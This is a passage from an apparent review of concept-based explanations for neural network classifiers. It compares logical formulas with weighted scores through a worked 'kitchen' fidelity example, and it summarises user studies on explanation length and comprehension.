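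The last row of the table is surprising, because defining a term once and reusing it usually seems tidier. It suggests that an explanation should not invent a label for a combination of concepts just to save space. Familiar phrases might be an exception. "Sports field" is probably easier to understand than the list of courts and pitches in Mu and Andreas's ten-concept formula, but the experiment did not test this.

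Participants also made significantly more mistakes on "what if" questions, which asked whether the answer would change if one observation changed, than when they had to predict a recommendation. Readers can answer a question like "would it still be in the class without the stripes?" from a formula but not from a TCAV score, though they may find the answer hard to work out.

### One classifier at three lengths

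Readers also pay for brevity, because a shorter explanation usually matches the network less often. Suppose a network labels a picture "kitchen" exactly when this formula holds:

(stove AND sink) OR (fridge AND cupboard AND worktop) OR (kettle AND toaster AND pan AND plate AND table)

Suppose also that each of the ten concepts is present in half of the pictures, independently of the others. The table compares shorter descriptions of this network. In the weighted sums, each concept counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not.

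| Literals or weights | Formula | Fidelity | Weighted sum | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | stove AND sink | 88.6% | stove + sink > 1.5 | 88.6% |
| 5 | (stove AND sink) OR (fridge AND cupboard AND worktop) | 97.9% | 5 × (stove + sink) + 2 × (fridge + cupboard + worktop) > 9.5 | 94.8% |
| 10 | the complete formula | 100% | 27 × (stove + sink) + 9 × (fridge + cupboard + worktop) + 2 × (kettle + toaster + pan + plate + table) > 53 | 95.4% |

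The two-literal formula is wrong when the stove and sink are not both present but at least one of the other ANDs holds, which has probability 3/4 × (1 − 7/8 × 31/32), or 11.4%. Adding three more literals removes most of these errors. The last five improve accuracy by only about two percentage points, so many readers would reasonably stop at the five-literal formula.

The weighted sum gains even less from its last five weights. The network accepts a picture with a fridge, a cupboard and a worktop but no stove or sink, yet the picture scores only 6 in the five-weight version, below the threshold of 9.5. The network also accepts a picture with just a stove and a sink, but it rejects one with just a stove, a fridge and a cupboard and one with just a sink and a worktop. The two accepted pictures together contain the same five concepts as the two rejected ones, so the two pairs have the same total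 score whatever the weights. If both accepted pictures pass the threshold, at least one of the rejected pictures must pass it too. Other weights might do slightly better than those in the table, but none can reach 100%.

The result would be reversed for a network that assigns the class whenever at least three of five concepts are present. Five equal weights would describe that network perfectly, while the five-literal formula for "at least two of the first three" would agree with it on only 81% of pictures. How long an explanation a reader needs therefore depends on whether its form suits the network.

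Most people choose explanations of medium length when they have a choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed workers how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network's output. Of these workers, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32. Canizales and colleagues produce hundreds of explanations for one picture, which is far more than this for a reader to take in, even if each explanation is short.

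But the chart the workers chose from showed how accurate the explanations were with perfect concept labels, and the fidelities in the kitchen example also assume that the reader recognises every concept. In the earlier task, going from 8 concepts to 32 nearly tripled the time per picture and left the accuracy of the predictions about the same. The additional concepts made the explanation more accurate when every concept was labelled correctly, but the workers' mistakes cancelled the gain. The workers also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

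### Comparing formulas with scores

The studies of formulas and the studies of scores used different people, subjects and tasks, so their results cannot be compared. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study were right 92.6% of the time, and workers in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study were right about 64% of the time. But Booth's participants read the facts of each case, while Ramaswamy's workers had to find them in a photograph.

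*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. It gave people rules, feature scores, examples or counterfactuals to help them decide on loan applications. In written comments, 12 participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, but 12 said they were hard to understand and lacked "reasoning". Eight found the feature scores helpful and clear. The complaint about reasoning is fair, because a rule gives a condition for the decision without explaining why that condition should matter. We can't rank the two forms from these counts. Participants also didn't have to recognise any concepts, because loan attributes such as income are already in the application.

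Other recent studies test what people have learned about a model by having them predict its output, which is better than asking for their opinions. In *VisionLogic* (2025), people study pictures together with a vision model's predictions and explanations, then predict its output for pictures without explanations. A control group never sees the explanations.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) instead asks people to predict a text's label while showing them the explanation for that same text. The explanation lists how much each concept contributes to each class, so people might succeed just by picking the class with the larger contributions, without learning anything that would help them with the next text.

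*ConSim* (2025) follows the same plan as *VisionLogic* but replaces the person with a language model. This makes it easier to test many explanation methods and could help discard those that carry no information. It cannot show how long a list of concepts people can handle, because a language model does not tire or skim as a person does.

These studies don't show whether readers understand formulas or scores better, because none of them tested both on comparable readers, with the same concepts and the same network. They do support advice on writing either kind of explanation, such as keeping it short, using concepts that people can recognise and avoiding "none of".

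A fair comparison of formulas and scores would have to choose its test pictures carefully. Suppose one group reads the formula for "striped triangle", another reads the TCAV scores, and both are asked to predict the network's output for a striped square. The first group can work out the answer from the formula, but the second has to guess, because the scores fit "striped OR triangle" equally well. For a network that adds up two signs of arthritis, a group that read the weights and the threshold could classify borderline knees that look identical under a formula that rounds each sign to present or absent. Using only one of these networks would largely determine which explanation did better in the study.
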